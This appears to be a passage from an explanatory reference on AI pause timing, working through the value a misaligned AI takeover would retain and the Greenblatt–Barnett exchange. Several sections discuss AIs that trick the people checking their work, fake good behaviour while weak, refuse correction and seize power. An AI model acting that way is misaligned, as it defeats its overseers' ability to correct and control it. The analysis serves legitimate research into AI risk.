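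This affects which estimates of *b* one can use. Ord's figures cover existential catastrophes, which by definition leave little of the future's potential, so a low *x* suits them. Wars and pandemics that kill hundreds of millions of people are much more likely, but civilisation would probably recover from most of them. An estimate of *b* that includes these disasters therefore needs a higher *x*. Combining it with an *x* of 0 would make waiting look far more dangerous than it is.

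The optimal pause depends on *x* and *f* only through the ratio of 1 − *x* to 1 − *f*, so it depends on how much a background catastrophe would destroy relative to a takeover. If both would destroy the same share of the future's value, the best pause under the earlier assumptions is thirty years, whether that share is 100% or 10%.

The danger in Gan's model is a case of this kind. Suppose the catastrophe that strikes during the wait is itself an AI takeover, by a system already in use. It then leaves a future worth *f*, just as a failed launch would. Setting *x* = *f* in the formula gives a go-ahead rate of *b*(1 − *p*), which does not depend on *f*. As long as *f* is below 1, people who disagree about its value should make the same choice, because they are comparing one chance of takeover with another.

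### Pauses that make the launch riskier

Much the same happens if a pause lets a worse-prepared developer take the lead. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 5 per cent chance that a careless rival launches first, and that the rival's misalignment risk is 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the paused developer. Each year of waiting then adds 1.5 percentage points of misalignment risk on average. Research has to remove at least this much each year before the pause does any good, and this part of the requirement is the same for every *f* below 1. Ordinary background risk raises the total to about 1.6 points a year at *f* = 0 and 2.5 at *f* = 0.9.

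For someone who puts *f* near zero, the rival therefore matters nearly twenty times as much as all the plagues and nuclear wars in the calculation. The 5 per cent is invented, but it would have to be very wrong to change which matters more.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model with two countries. The follower starts six months behind, and its safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate. Most of its progress comes from ideas that leak out of the leading country, and fewer leak as the gap narrows, so it needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has paused. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for a year and works on safety, the chance falls to 29 per cent. A pause longer than a year would let the follower overtake the leader.

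Some weaker restrictions do worse than racing. Ignoring the follower, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But with the follower included, the cap raises the chance that someone causes one from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to catch up when its own systems are most dangerous.

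These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. On that assumption, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each country's programme runs to completion regardless, the chance is 79 per cent.

An agreement between the two countries would avoid handing over the lead, but it may not last. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheats can catch up. After a two-year pause, the trailing country could catch up in less than six months instead of twelve. That leaves the other side less time to notice and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive to deter cheating. With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring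 costs half as much. The optimal pauses calculated from Binder's model last decades, so they would need much cheaper monitoring or a different kind of agreement.

A rival might also be competent but hostile. Its AI would do what its leaders intend, so the future would count as aligned by the definition used here, though it might be a worse one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If so, a developer that races to avoid losing accepts a higher chance of the worse outcome to lower the chance of the milder one. But someone who thinks that a misaligned AI would retain most of the future's value, and that a hostile government would not, should consider the hostile government's victory the worse outcome.

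War could make any developer less careful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that even regional wars create time pressure and shortages, which tempt governments to deploy AI agents before anyone has checked them properly. It acknowledges that war could have the opposite effect, since a failure during a war can be disastrous and commanders may prefer systems they know. If the first effect is stronger, a long wait carries a risk that *b* leaves out, because a war that civilisation survives could still raise the misalignment risk.

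Similarly, if chips keep improving during a pause, more organisations will be able to afford a superintelligent system when it ends, and McAleese expects some of them to be too poor to employ a safety team. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that developers could start using all the accumulated computing power almost overnight, and that governments that foresee such a jump may keep extending the pause. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

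A pause that can't be lifted counts as another background catastrophe in the calculation, with *x* equal to the value of a future without advanced AI. If that value is close to zero and the pause has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent each year, *b* rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent. The optimal pause then falls from thirty years to seven at *f* = 0, and to zero if *f* is above a half.

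## What numbers have people given, and what pauses do they imply?

Very few of the people who argue about pausing AI have put a number on the retained fraction. Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett did so in a comment thread between 20 and 24 December 2023, while arguing about how long a delay would be worth. They turned out to hold nearly the same *f*, but their other figures imply very different pauses. (The thresholds and pause lengths calculated from their figures are this reference's own.)

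### The exchange

Barnett (2023) began the thread on 15 December with *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, which asked the EA Forum for the best case that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. He disagreed with most of the forum's users about this and wanted an article to reply to. Three days later he added that he suspected many of them would let 90 per cent of humans die, of ageing for instance, if that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. He thought this meant valuing "the human species" far above actual human lives.

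Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied on 20 December that moral disagreements of this kind rarely change what anyone should do, with pausing AI perhaps the most important exception. He wrote under Barnett's post that people who care mainly about the long-term future should keep waiting until another year of delay lowers the risk by only about as much as other dangers add to it. He guessed that this point comes at 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points a year, which is a go-ahead rate in the sense used here. The other dangers include a nuclear war whose survivors go on to build AI far less safely, and gradual shifts in power between countries.

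Barnett at first read this number as the total risk at which Greenblatt would launch. He replied that about 10 per cent was more reasonable and that waiting for the risk to fall below 0.1 per cent would be intolerable. When Greenblatt explained that he meant the yearly fall in risk, Barnett found the view more reasonable but said he would still set the number higher.

On 23 December Greenblatt said he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, and thought it would then keep 50 to 90 per cent of the value it would have under human control. He put the figure at 10 to 30 per cent for AIs that had taken over. He had low confidence in his answers to the moral questions involved, and could imagine learning facts about AIs that would make him feel much better about a takeover. Barnett thought it bizarre to rank aliens above AIs, since AIs learn from human data.

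Greenblatt came to suspect that they were talking past each other, so he asked exactly how much value Barnett thought a takeover would lose. Barnett gave four estimates on 24 December but said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers.

| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

### What Barnett's figures imply

On Barnett's figures, a century-long pause that removes all of the misalignment risk leads to a future worth 50 for certain. Launching now is worth 100 if the AI is aligned and 15 if it isn't, so its expected value is 100 − 85*p*, where *p* is the probability of misalignment. The pause is therefore better only if *p* is above 50/85, or about 59 per cent.

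The next table repeats the calculation with other values for an unaligned AI built now.

| Value of unaligned AI built now | Risk above which a century's pause pays, if it removes all risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 15% (Barnett) | 59% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | never |

Even someone who thinks a takeover would destroy everything should reject this pause unless the risk today is above 50 per cent. If an unaligned AI would preserve half the value, launching at once is never worse than waiting, because the worst result of launching is as good as the certain result of the pause.

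A century of research might not remove all the risk. If it only halved the risk, the threshold on Barnett's figures would rise from 59 to 69 per cent.

These thresholds are high, but a century is a long pause. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 25 per cent. Suppose that is the risk today and a pause would remove all of it. If the value of an aligned future halves every hundred years, the break-even pause is 34 years. If the only loss from pausing were lost galaxies, it would be over 200 million years.

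### Where the two disagree

Greenblatt puts *f* between 0.1 and 0.3, a range that includes Barnett's 0.15. The choice of *f* within that range makes little difference to Greenblatt's own conclusions, because it changes the go-ahead rate far less than the tenfold range he gives for that rate. For example, if background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research has already cut the misalignment risk to 2 per cent, raising *f* from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the go-ahead rate from 0.11 to 0.14 percentage points a year, an increase of 29 per cent. With a misalignment risk of 25 per cent, the increase would be 37 per cent.

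Even this probably overstates the effect of *f*. Some of the dangers on his list do harm by making an AI takeover more likely, and *f* cancels out for those, as it did with the careless rival.

People disagree much more about how much value is lost by delaying. A fall from 100 to 50 over a century is about 0.7 per cent a year, if the loss is steady. That is seven times the top of Greenblatt's range and about seven million times the loss from unreachable galaxies at Bostrom's rate. The table shows how these differences affect the optimal pause. As in the earlier examples, the risk starts at 25 per cent and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year. The table treats Greenblatt's go-ahead rates as background risks, since he equated the two.

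| Figures from | *f* | Yearly cost of delay | Risk at launch | Optimal pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, lowest cost | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 54 years |
| Greenblatt, lowest cost | 0.3 | 0.01% | 0.14% | 52 years |
| Greenblatt, highest cost | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 31 years |
| Greenblatt, highest cost | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 29 years |
| Barnett | 0.15 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 12 years |

The pause changes by two or three years across Greenblatt's range for *f*, and by 23 years across his range for the cost. If Barnett adopted Greenblatt's *f*, his pause would be between 10 and 12 years, so almost none of the difference between their pauses comes from what they think AIs would do with the universe.

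The risks at launch also fit what Greenblatt and Barnett each wrote. Greenblatt expected the final risk to be "notably higher" than 0.1 per cent, perhaps more than ten times as high, and Barnett's first reaction was to suggest a total of around 10 per cent.

### Why delay costs so much on Barnett's view

Another commenter asked what made the value of aligned AI fall by half in a century, and whether the figure included the chance of extinction before then. Barnett replied that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, and present values. He also cares about there being sentient life with good experiences. He wrote that much of this will be gone in a hundred years. He called the explanation short and imprecise and said a full one would need its own post.

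So most of the loss seems to come from people dying and their culture changing before aligned AI arrives. The loss is about the right size for that, since at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, nearly 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, close to the 0.7 per cent that Barnett's numbers imply. Earlier in the thread, Greenblatt had also guessed that the go-ahead rate would be one percentage point a year for someone who cares only about existing people and sees strongly diminishing returns to longer and richer lives. With a 25 per cent risk, Barnett's figures give 0.64 percentage points.

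The two values of *f* therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Greenblatt was estimating how well AIs would use the universe's resources, and he thought that literal human extinction would add little to the badness of a takeover. Barnett was ranking outcomes by everything he cares about, including people alive today, whom an unaligned AI built tomorrow might kill. On a total utilitarian view, he might give a higher fraction. His figures for AI built in a century, 25 against 50, give a ratio of one half, though the rise from 15 to 25 also bears on the separate question of whether a pause changes the long-run outcome at all. The near-agreement on *f* is partly a coincidence, so it would be a mistake to treat the two values as independent measurements of one quantity.

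Barnett's objection about aliens could matter more than whether *f* is 0.15 or 0.3. If he is right that AIs trained on human data would be no worse than aliens, and Greenblatt is right about aliens, *f* would be between 0.5 and 0.9. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent, the optimal pause in the table would then fall from about 30 years to 25 if *f* is 0.5, or to 9 if *f* is 0.9. Greenblatt resists this mainly because he thinks that if an AI has taken over, its makers probably failed to give it good values.

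### How much risk would a pause remove?

Barnett and Greenblatt also disagree about Δ*p*, the amount by which a pause lowers the risk. For short pauses, this disagreement matters more than the other two.

In another exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt argued that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less is achievable and could cut existential risk by about half, or even more, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. Barnett doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

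Suppose the risk is 25 per cent today, as Greenblatt thinks. On his estimate of the value lost to delay, a five-year pause must lower the risk by at least 0.04 to 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. On Barnett's estimate, it must lower the risk by about 3 points. Greenblatt expects a reduction of 12.5 points. If he is right, the pause is well worthwhile on Barnett's values too, and raises the expected value from 79 to 86, where aligned AI built tomorrow is worth 100. If the pause lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, it isn't worthwhile on any of these estimates.

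In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and that delay would not meaningfully lower the small risk there is. Aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because wide use exposed problems that engineers fixed in later versions, not because anyone halted development to think. He believes AI is following the same pattern, since models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines. He sees no evidence that models are faking this good behaviour to make people complacent.

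He also says that a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be if it cut the risk by only one. Both judgments fit his 2023 figures, which put the break-even rate at a bit over half a point a year. The ten-year delay would reduce risk by 0.1 points a year, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt would therefore be roughly indifferent to that delay if other dangers are as high as he fears, and should accept it if they are lower.

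The historical argument is partly right, because researchers can't fix faults they haven't seen, and a pause that stopped all work with advanced systems would teach them little. But a pause on building stronger models would leave existing ones in use. People would keep finding problems with those and would have longer to fix them before the next generation arrived. One of the first replies to Barnett argued that if we learn by adapting to a technology as it spreads, very fast progress makes learning harder, which weakens the case for speeding it up.

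The comparison with aeroplanes also works only if failures are survivable. Engineers could learn from a crash because it left the industry intact. Nobody would get a second attempt after a successful AI takeover, so people would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether there will be enough of these. Good behaviour in everyday use doesn't settle whether a model is aligned, because one that behaved well only while it was too weak to do otherwise would look much the same to most users.

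I don't think either figure has much behind it, Greenblatt's factor of two included.

Nobody has measured how alignment research lowers the chance of a takeover, and a person's guess about it can easily affect the result more than every other number in the calculation.

### Other published values

Most other writers on this question put *f* near zero, often without giving a number. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes one prevailing approach to improving the future as trying to avoid outcomes of roughly zero value, such as extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the milder prediction that a takeover would leave the future "much less good" whether or not humans survive it.

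Nate Soares gave a more detailed answer in a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's draft. Bensinger asked him to sort futures by whether they are controlled by humans with aligned superintelligence, humans who never build superintelligence, aliens, or misaligned AI. For each, Soares estimated the chances of outcomes ranging from a "strong utopia", with at least 95 per cent of the possible value, to dystopias, with futures about as good as an empty universe in between. He stressed that the probabilities were off the cuff.

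He ranked the four in the order just given and suspected a large drop in value at each step. He expected humans without superintelligence to do orders of magnitude worse than humans with it, and aliens to do orders of magnitude worse still. If "orders of magnitude" means at least a factor of a hundred each time, *f* is below one in ten thousand, because he ranked misaligned AI below aliens. Greenblatt also ranks aliens above misaligned AI, but gives both far higher values.

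Yet this large disagreement barely changes how long to wait. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, lowering *f* from 0.1 to zero lengthens the optimal pause by about one year.

A calculation posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024 assessed a pause using a value near zero for a bad outcome. Its author supposed that superintelligence built by 2034 has a 50 per cent chance of going well, and that waiting until 2100 raises this to 70 per cent. The author valued a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars and assumed that the delay would lose 1 per cent of that. A bad outcome counted as a loss of 10¹⁸ dollars, the value of a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, which is a hundred-millionth of the gain from a good one. On these assumptions, the pause raises the expected value from about 5 × 10²⁵ to about 7 × 10²⁵ dollars, and the author thought no reasonable choice of numbers would reverse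 the result.

One commenter objected that a universe full of AIs pursuing something pointless, such as making paperclips, might still contain a lot of value if each of them had even a little. With the author's other figures, though, the pause remains the better choice until *f* exceeds 0.95, so the AIs' future would have to be almost as good as the aligned one. The argument is weaker on how much value delay loses. The author assumes a loss of one per cent over 66 years, or about 0.015 per cent a year, which is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range. With Barnett's 0.7 per cent a year and his *f* of 0.15, launching in 2034 is worth 0.58 of the best outcome and waiting until 2100 is worth about half, so launching in 2034 is the better choice.

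A rough research note from Forethought, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, has figures for the other half of the ratio, the value of a future without an AI takeover. Two researchers each estimated the chance that such a future would come close to the best possible one. Each estimate is the product of the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that the world doesn't go wrong as those people reflect on their values and combine them. One researcher's estimate was 14 to 27 per cent, depending on when AI automates its own research, and the other's was about 4 to 7 per cent. They differed mostly on whether the people in charge would have good enough values, which the first gave a 55 to 65 per cent chance and the second 14 to 20 per cent.

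The note counts preventing a takeover as gaining this whole amount, which in effect sets *f* to zero. If *f* isn't zero, a lower value for the human future makes it larger. For example, if a misaligned AI would achieve 1 per cent of the best possible value, *f* is about 0.04 on the most optimistic of these estimates and about 0.23 on the most pessimistic.

The estimates in the Forethought note also depend heavily on when AI arrives. Both researchers rate a future without takeover 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if the automation of AI research comes in 2035 rather than 2027. If it comes in 2045, the value is lower than for 2035, by more than a third on one set of figures and nearly half on the other, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. These estimates compare worlds where AI happens to arrive at different times, so a deliberate pause might not have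 the same effects. If it did, a pause from 2027 to 2035 would be worthwhile even without reducing takeover risk, but extending it to 2045 would reduce the future's value by several per cent a year, far more than on Barnett's figures.

Human misrule could even push *f* above 1 in some cases. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* says AIs will probably be more ethical than humans on average, judging by how today's systems compare with people. But it says the fair comparison is between the kind of human who would seize power and the kind of AI that would. That comparison would determine the relevant *f* if a pause prevented an AI takeover but let a dictator take control.

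The pages of argument about 2023's four numbers have not led to many more.

Bostrom's 2026 timing model doesn't use *f* because it leaves out future people. In an essay from the same year, Barnett calls an AI takeover a local disaster rather than an astronomical one, which might suggest an *f* close to 1. A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that this is true only if the AIs' future and the human one differ in value by less than one part in a billion. Barnett didn't defend that close a match, but answered that preventing a takeover may only delay the loss of human control. That is a claim about how long the benefit lasts, and it doesn't imply a value for *f*.

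### How much work lies behind the estimates

Greenblatt wrote in 2023 that he had spent perhaps one working day thinking about how much worse AI control would be than human control. He guessed that everyone whose judgement he would trust had spent, in total, less than three years of full-time work on the question, which he found striking given how much the answer matters for the long-term future. Barnett had barely considered his exact figures. In the Forethought note, one researcher describes several of the inputs as "illegible guesses".

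The estimates are not independent either. Most of these writers know each other's work, and Greenblatt largely endorsed an earlier essay by Paul Christiano on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. The values may cluster between 0 and 0.3 only because a small group of people have read the same arguments.

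## Why would a misaligned future keep little of the value, or most of it?

The retained fraction compares two futures, so people can disagree about it because they expect different things of AIs or because they expect different things of humans. Let the best future that anyone could realistically bring about be worth 1. If a human-led future would reach a share *h* of that value, and a misaligned one a share *a*, then

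*f* = *a* / *h*

A poor human-led future therefore raises *f*, even if the AIs' future is poor as well. (The worked examples with invented numbers in this section are this reference's own.)

### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts, and that a future missing just one of them might be worth nothing. An AI that didn't mind boredom might fill the galaxies with a single perfect experience, repeated forever. An AI that cared about everything humans care about except conscious experience might build a civilisation that makes great discoveries with nobody to enjoy them. He concluded that unless the future inherits human values in detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. On this view, *a* is close to zero, and apparently *f* is too.

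The AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that these examples involve rather special ways of being slightly wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a more general argument in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The best candidate he finds is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two similar sets of values agree about most everyday choices. But a superintelligence that can rearrange whole galaxies has vastly more options, and it will pick the one that scores highest on its own values. Among options that extreme, this agreement may disappear completely. A top score on the AI's values would then be no guide to the score on ours, and we should expect about as much value as in a random arrangement of matter.

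Carlsmith then asks why this argument wouldn't apply to humans as well. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about a great deal in ordinary life with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But if each had a universe to arrange, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty. Humans share bodies, genes and upbringings that AIs lack, but nobody has shown that this is enough to exempt them from the general argument.

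So extreme fragility lowers *h* along with *a*, at least for anyone who doesn't expect to be personally in charge. It gives a low *f* only if the differences between people and AIs are large enough to destroy most of the future's value and the differences among people are not. That may well be true, and Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But it depends on how different AIs will be from people, which the Goodhart argument doesn't establish.

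*Formalizing the fragility of values* disputes the premise, starting from the idea that small changes in values usually have small effects. If values are shaped something like a smooth bowl, with the best outcome at the bottom, then an AI that aims slightly to one side still ends up near the bottom. The exception is putting a minus sign in front of the whole formula, a tiny edit that makes the AI seek the worst possible outcome. On this view, a nearly aligned AI would usually give an *f* close to 1, with a small chance of a very negative *f*.

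Whether a misaligned future keeps little of the value or most of it depends largely on how the parts of value combine. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays in *Better Futures*, discuss value as a product of factors. Suppose there are ten factors, and that humans would score 0.8 on each and AIs 0.7. If the factors add up, *f* is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. If they multiply, the human future is worth 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, and the AIs' future is worth 0.03, so *f* is 0.26. When factors multiply, *f* is zero if the AIs score zero on any one of them, which is Yudkowsky's case.

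Paperclips may also be a misleading example. An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest that ended up with slightly odd ideas of what those words mean would start out much closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser would. It might take very extreme optimisation to make its values diverge far from human ones, and powerful agents may not all optimise that hard.

### What would a takeover reveal about the AI?

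Many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano suggested in 2018 that this feeling comes from thinking of AIs as our children, and that it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising profit, or some leftover version of profit that no longer benefits anyone. This might be valuable in itself, but it's far from obvious that it would be.

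He added that neither analogy is remotely accurate. Still, the corporate analogy highlights selection by results, which is how developers improve much of what AIs do. In the 2023 exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt imagined an AI that had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting low-quality web text. Its developers had then selected it for results, often rewarding it for tricking the people checking its work. He thought this was somewhat worse than the typical case. But an AI with that history would have learned human concepts without necessarily caring about what they refer to.

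Greenblatt's other argument is that *f* depends on the AIs that would actually take over, and these are unlikely to be typical. By a takeover he means something like a coup, which nearly always goes against the intentions of the AI's makers. If one happens, the makers probably failed to give the AI the values they wanted.

For example, suppose 80 per cent of the AIs developers might build have decent values and would create a future worth 0.8 times as much as the aligned one. The other 20 per cent have bad values and would create a future worth 0.05 times as much. The average is 0.65. But if a decent AI has a 5 per cent chance of seizing power and a bad one has a 50 per cent chance, only 29 per cent of takeovers are by decent AIs, and *f* drops to 0.26.

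Barnett didn't think a takeover would be strong evidence about an AI's values. He replied that evolution and culture also reward deception, that humans are also ruthless about survival and status, and that many people would give a false answer if asked what they'd do as dictator. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks training gives AIs uniquely bad incentives. But it doesn't really answer the point about selection, since a human who had seized the world would also be worse than the average human. If a pause would lead to ordinary human government, the comparison is between an AI that has seized the world and humans who haven't.

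Forethought's essay comparing human and AI takeovers takes a middle position. A takeover would mostly show that developers had failed to teach the AI rules such as not lying, or to make it accept correction. It would be weaker evidence that the AI had bad aims. An AI that broke every promise to its developers might still run a fairly good civilisation. In the calculation above, if decent and bad AIs were equally likely to seize power, *f* would stay at 0.65.

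The essay's high opinion of today's AIs is based on an impression of their behaviour rather than on measurement, but most people who use them would probably recognise that impression. It counts against the idea that training on human text inevitably produces something monstrous. Barnett makes a similar point when he says that developers put AIs under pressure to be almost inhumanly altruistic.

Still, good conduct from present models gives limited information about *f*. A test of a model's values, however well designed, examines a system that has not taken over anything. The AI that matters is a later one that has just overruled its makers and has as long as it likes to reconsider its goals. Carlsmith describes the worry that reflection is mostly unconstrained: an agent with false beliefs about the world will run into trouble, but nothing comparable corrects an agent whose goals drift. A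 model that gives sensible answers about how to divide a charity's budget might have very strange ideas about how to divide a galaxy. (So might a person.)

Christiano also worried about judging AIs by how they come across. Developers will be able to make AIs that are better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubts that such an AI should inherit the universe may look like a moral monster. He thought people tend to confuse whether an AI can be harmed with whether it wants good things, but a conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to put in charge.

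### Would the AIs be conscious, and does it matter?

In 2024 Barnett made the most detailed case for a high *f*. He argued that, on a total utilitarian view, it is unclear whether an aligned future would be better than a misaligned one, so the value of alignment work is plausibly about neutral. That suggests an *f* of around 1, with a wide margin on both sides. His 2023 numbers implied a much lower *f* of 0.15, but they also reflected his concern for people alive today.

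Barnett first argued that misaligned AIs may be conscious, whereas many people who picture a worthless AI future imagine machines that aren't. Consciousness has probably evolved more than once, he argued, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it and their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do as well as a brain. An AI with a strange goal could still have a rich inner life, just as a person can be delighted to get a luxury watch, which is about as arbitrary a thing to want as a paperclip.

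Whether this raises *f* depends on the kind of utilitarianism. Hedonistic utilitarians count only how good or bad experiences feel. Preference utilitarians count whether beings get what they want, and some would include beings that feel nothing. The table compares the two views for several AI futures. Each future has as many minds as the aligned one unless noted otherwise.

| The misaligned future | *f* if only feelings count | *f* if satisfied preferences count |
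|---|---|---|
| Unconscious AIs get what they want | 0 | up to about 1 |
| Conscious AIs enjoy getting what they want | about 1 | about 1 |
| Conscious AIs reach their goals but suffer along the way | could be below 0 | could be well above 0 |
| One AI controls everything and creates no other minds | near 0 | near 0 |

Someone could therefore know every fact about an AI civilisation and still not know whether *f* was 0 or 1. The last row is easy to overlook. Even on the preference version, a single satisfied paperclip maximiser is only one satisfied individual, unless its preferences count for more because it is so large. Barnett's argument depends on a populous civilisation, and someone replied to him that most people who expect disaster from unaligned AI don't picture a civilisation.

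A hedonist would be wrong to multiply *f* by the probability that AIs can be conscious, because the aligned future would probably consist mostly of digital minds too. Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay is vastly higher with simulated people than with biological humans alone. If no computer can be conscious, nearly all of the value at stake disappears from both futures. A total utilitarian who weighs each possibility by how much is at stake can therefore almost ignore that case.

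If some digital minds are conscious and others aren't, and people would take care to build the conscious kind, *f* would be lower. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated the 2024 essay with Barnett, gave a reason to think this might be the case. Animals have to learn and act with the same brain, and pain and pleasure help them do it. In the usual way of training an AI, a separate process adjusts the system after it acts, and the AI never receives the reward as an input, so it may have no need to feel anything. Shah put the chance that something like this is right at perhaps 20 per cent, and called the number very made-up.

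Barnett doubted that people would take such care. He expected them to build AIs mainly to produce goods and services, and so to choose whichever kind was cheaper, conscious or not. He thought the cheaper kind would be much the same whoever was in charge.

If a misaligned future contains conscious beings, *f* could also be negative. A reply to Christiano's essay quoted a paper on the risk of vast future suffering, which noted that pain presumably evolved because it guides behaviour well. A superintelligence that needed billions of workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no motive to look for a less painful design. How bad this would be depends partly on how much weight pain gets relative to pleasure. MacAskill estimates in draft work that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much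 weight as happiness. Suppose an aligned future contains ten units of happiness and a misaligned one contains ten of happiness and two of suffering. Then *f* is 0.8 if the two count equally, zero if suffering counts five times as much, and −1 if it counts ten times as much.

Greenblatt is less worried about harm as a by-product. He expects that serious economic activity would look similar under humans and AIs, and that once technology reaches its limits, the cheapest methods usually won't involve suffering. For instance, the cheapest way to make meat probably won't involve an animal. If so, most of the suffering in a misaligned future would have to come from agents who wanted it.

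### Does anyone have to aim at value?

Barnett also argued that few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. He was replying to a common reason for preferring an aligned future, which is that some people do want this and AIs that shared human preferences would help them do it. Most of the conscious creatures that humans bring into existence are animals they intend to eat. Most people would also keep wild places wild, though a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds, and no government has tried the drastic measures to raise birth rates that total utilitarianism might recommend.

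On this view, people would mostly use aligned AI to consume more, and unaligned AIs would consume too. Barnett saw no reason for a utilitarian to prefer one kind of consumption to the other. Since AIs learn from human writing, he also expected them to pick up moral ideas from it. They might even turn out more utilitarian than humans, since he thought humans were not very utilitarian.

Greenblatt instead expects nearly all the value to come from agents who deliberately set out to create it, since a computer designed to run wonderful lives could hold far more value than one designed to run a factory. The people who want to build such computers may be a minority, but they wouldn't need majority support to do it. If 90 per cent of wealth belongs to people competing for status, they will bid up the price of land on Earth and of the prettiest stars. The people who own the other 10 per cent can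 then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

The next table shows how much depends on this if humans devote 10 per cent of resources to creating value deliberately and AIs devote 1 per cent. It leaves out such bargains.

| Value from resources aimed at value, compared with ordinary use | Retained fraction *f* |
|---|---|
| the same | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 0.57 |
| 100 times as much | 0.18 |
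| 1,000 times as much | 0.11 |

If deliberate effort is no better than ordinary consumption, nobody should pause to prevent a takeover. If it is ten times as good, the optimal pause is about 22 years under the earlier assumptions (a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, and a background risk of 0.1 per cent). If it is a thousand times as good, the optimal pause is only seven years longer.

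Barnett objected that an AI that makes itself blissfully happy for selfish reasons creates as much happiness as one that does the same for somebody else. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so there would be few of them to enjoy it, and that ten billion humans with a galaxy each would be a very inefficient way to produce happiness. He also suspects that AIs trained by current methods will care about achieving certain outcomes rather than about their own experiences. Barnett replied that population size could instead favor the AIs. If alignment leads to a few extremely rich humans, a huge population of poorer AIs might be better by utilitarian standards.

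I think Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, because a utilitarian cares how many good lives there are, and selfish consumption doesn't tend to maximise that number. But his argument supports a low *f* only if AIs would put a smaller share of their resources towards good ends than humans would. If both shares in the table were 10 per cent, *f* would be 1 in every row.

Greenblatt expects a smaller share of the value from AIs than from humans because he thinks thoughtful humans who reflect for long enough will tend to converge on views like his, while training will leave AIs with messy and rather specific values that don't. He adds that even two agents who both want to create the best possible experiences may disagree about which experiences those are, and each could easily think the other's choice a hundred times less valuable. Barnett asks why humans should be more inclined to reflect,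 or to spend more on altruism once they have, but neither goes much further than stating what he expects.

Shah offered a small model of the disagreement. In it, one could build a million sets of values out of human moral concepts, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. A future that aligned AIs shaped for everyone's benefit would give your values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI has values picked at random from the million, so your values get an expected weight of one in a million. That makes *f* equal to 0.001.

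In this model, *f* is the number of value systems that humans hold divided by the number an AI might end up with. For Barnett to be right, something would have to narrow the AI's possible values. If training on human data narrowed them from a million to two thousand, *f* would be a half. Barnett's own reply was that wanting there to be lots of good experiences is a fairly simple idea that many kinds of conscious mind might arrive at, so utilitarianism isn't an arbitrary item on a long list. Shah thought humans arrive at utilitarianism because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and saw no particular reason to expect empathy in an AI.

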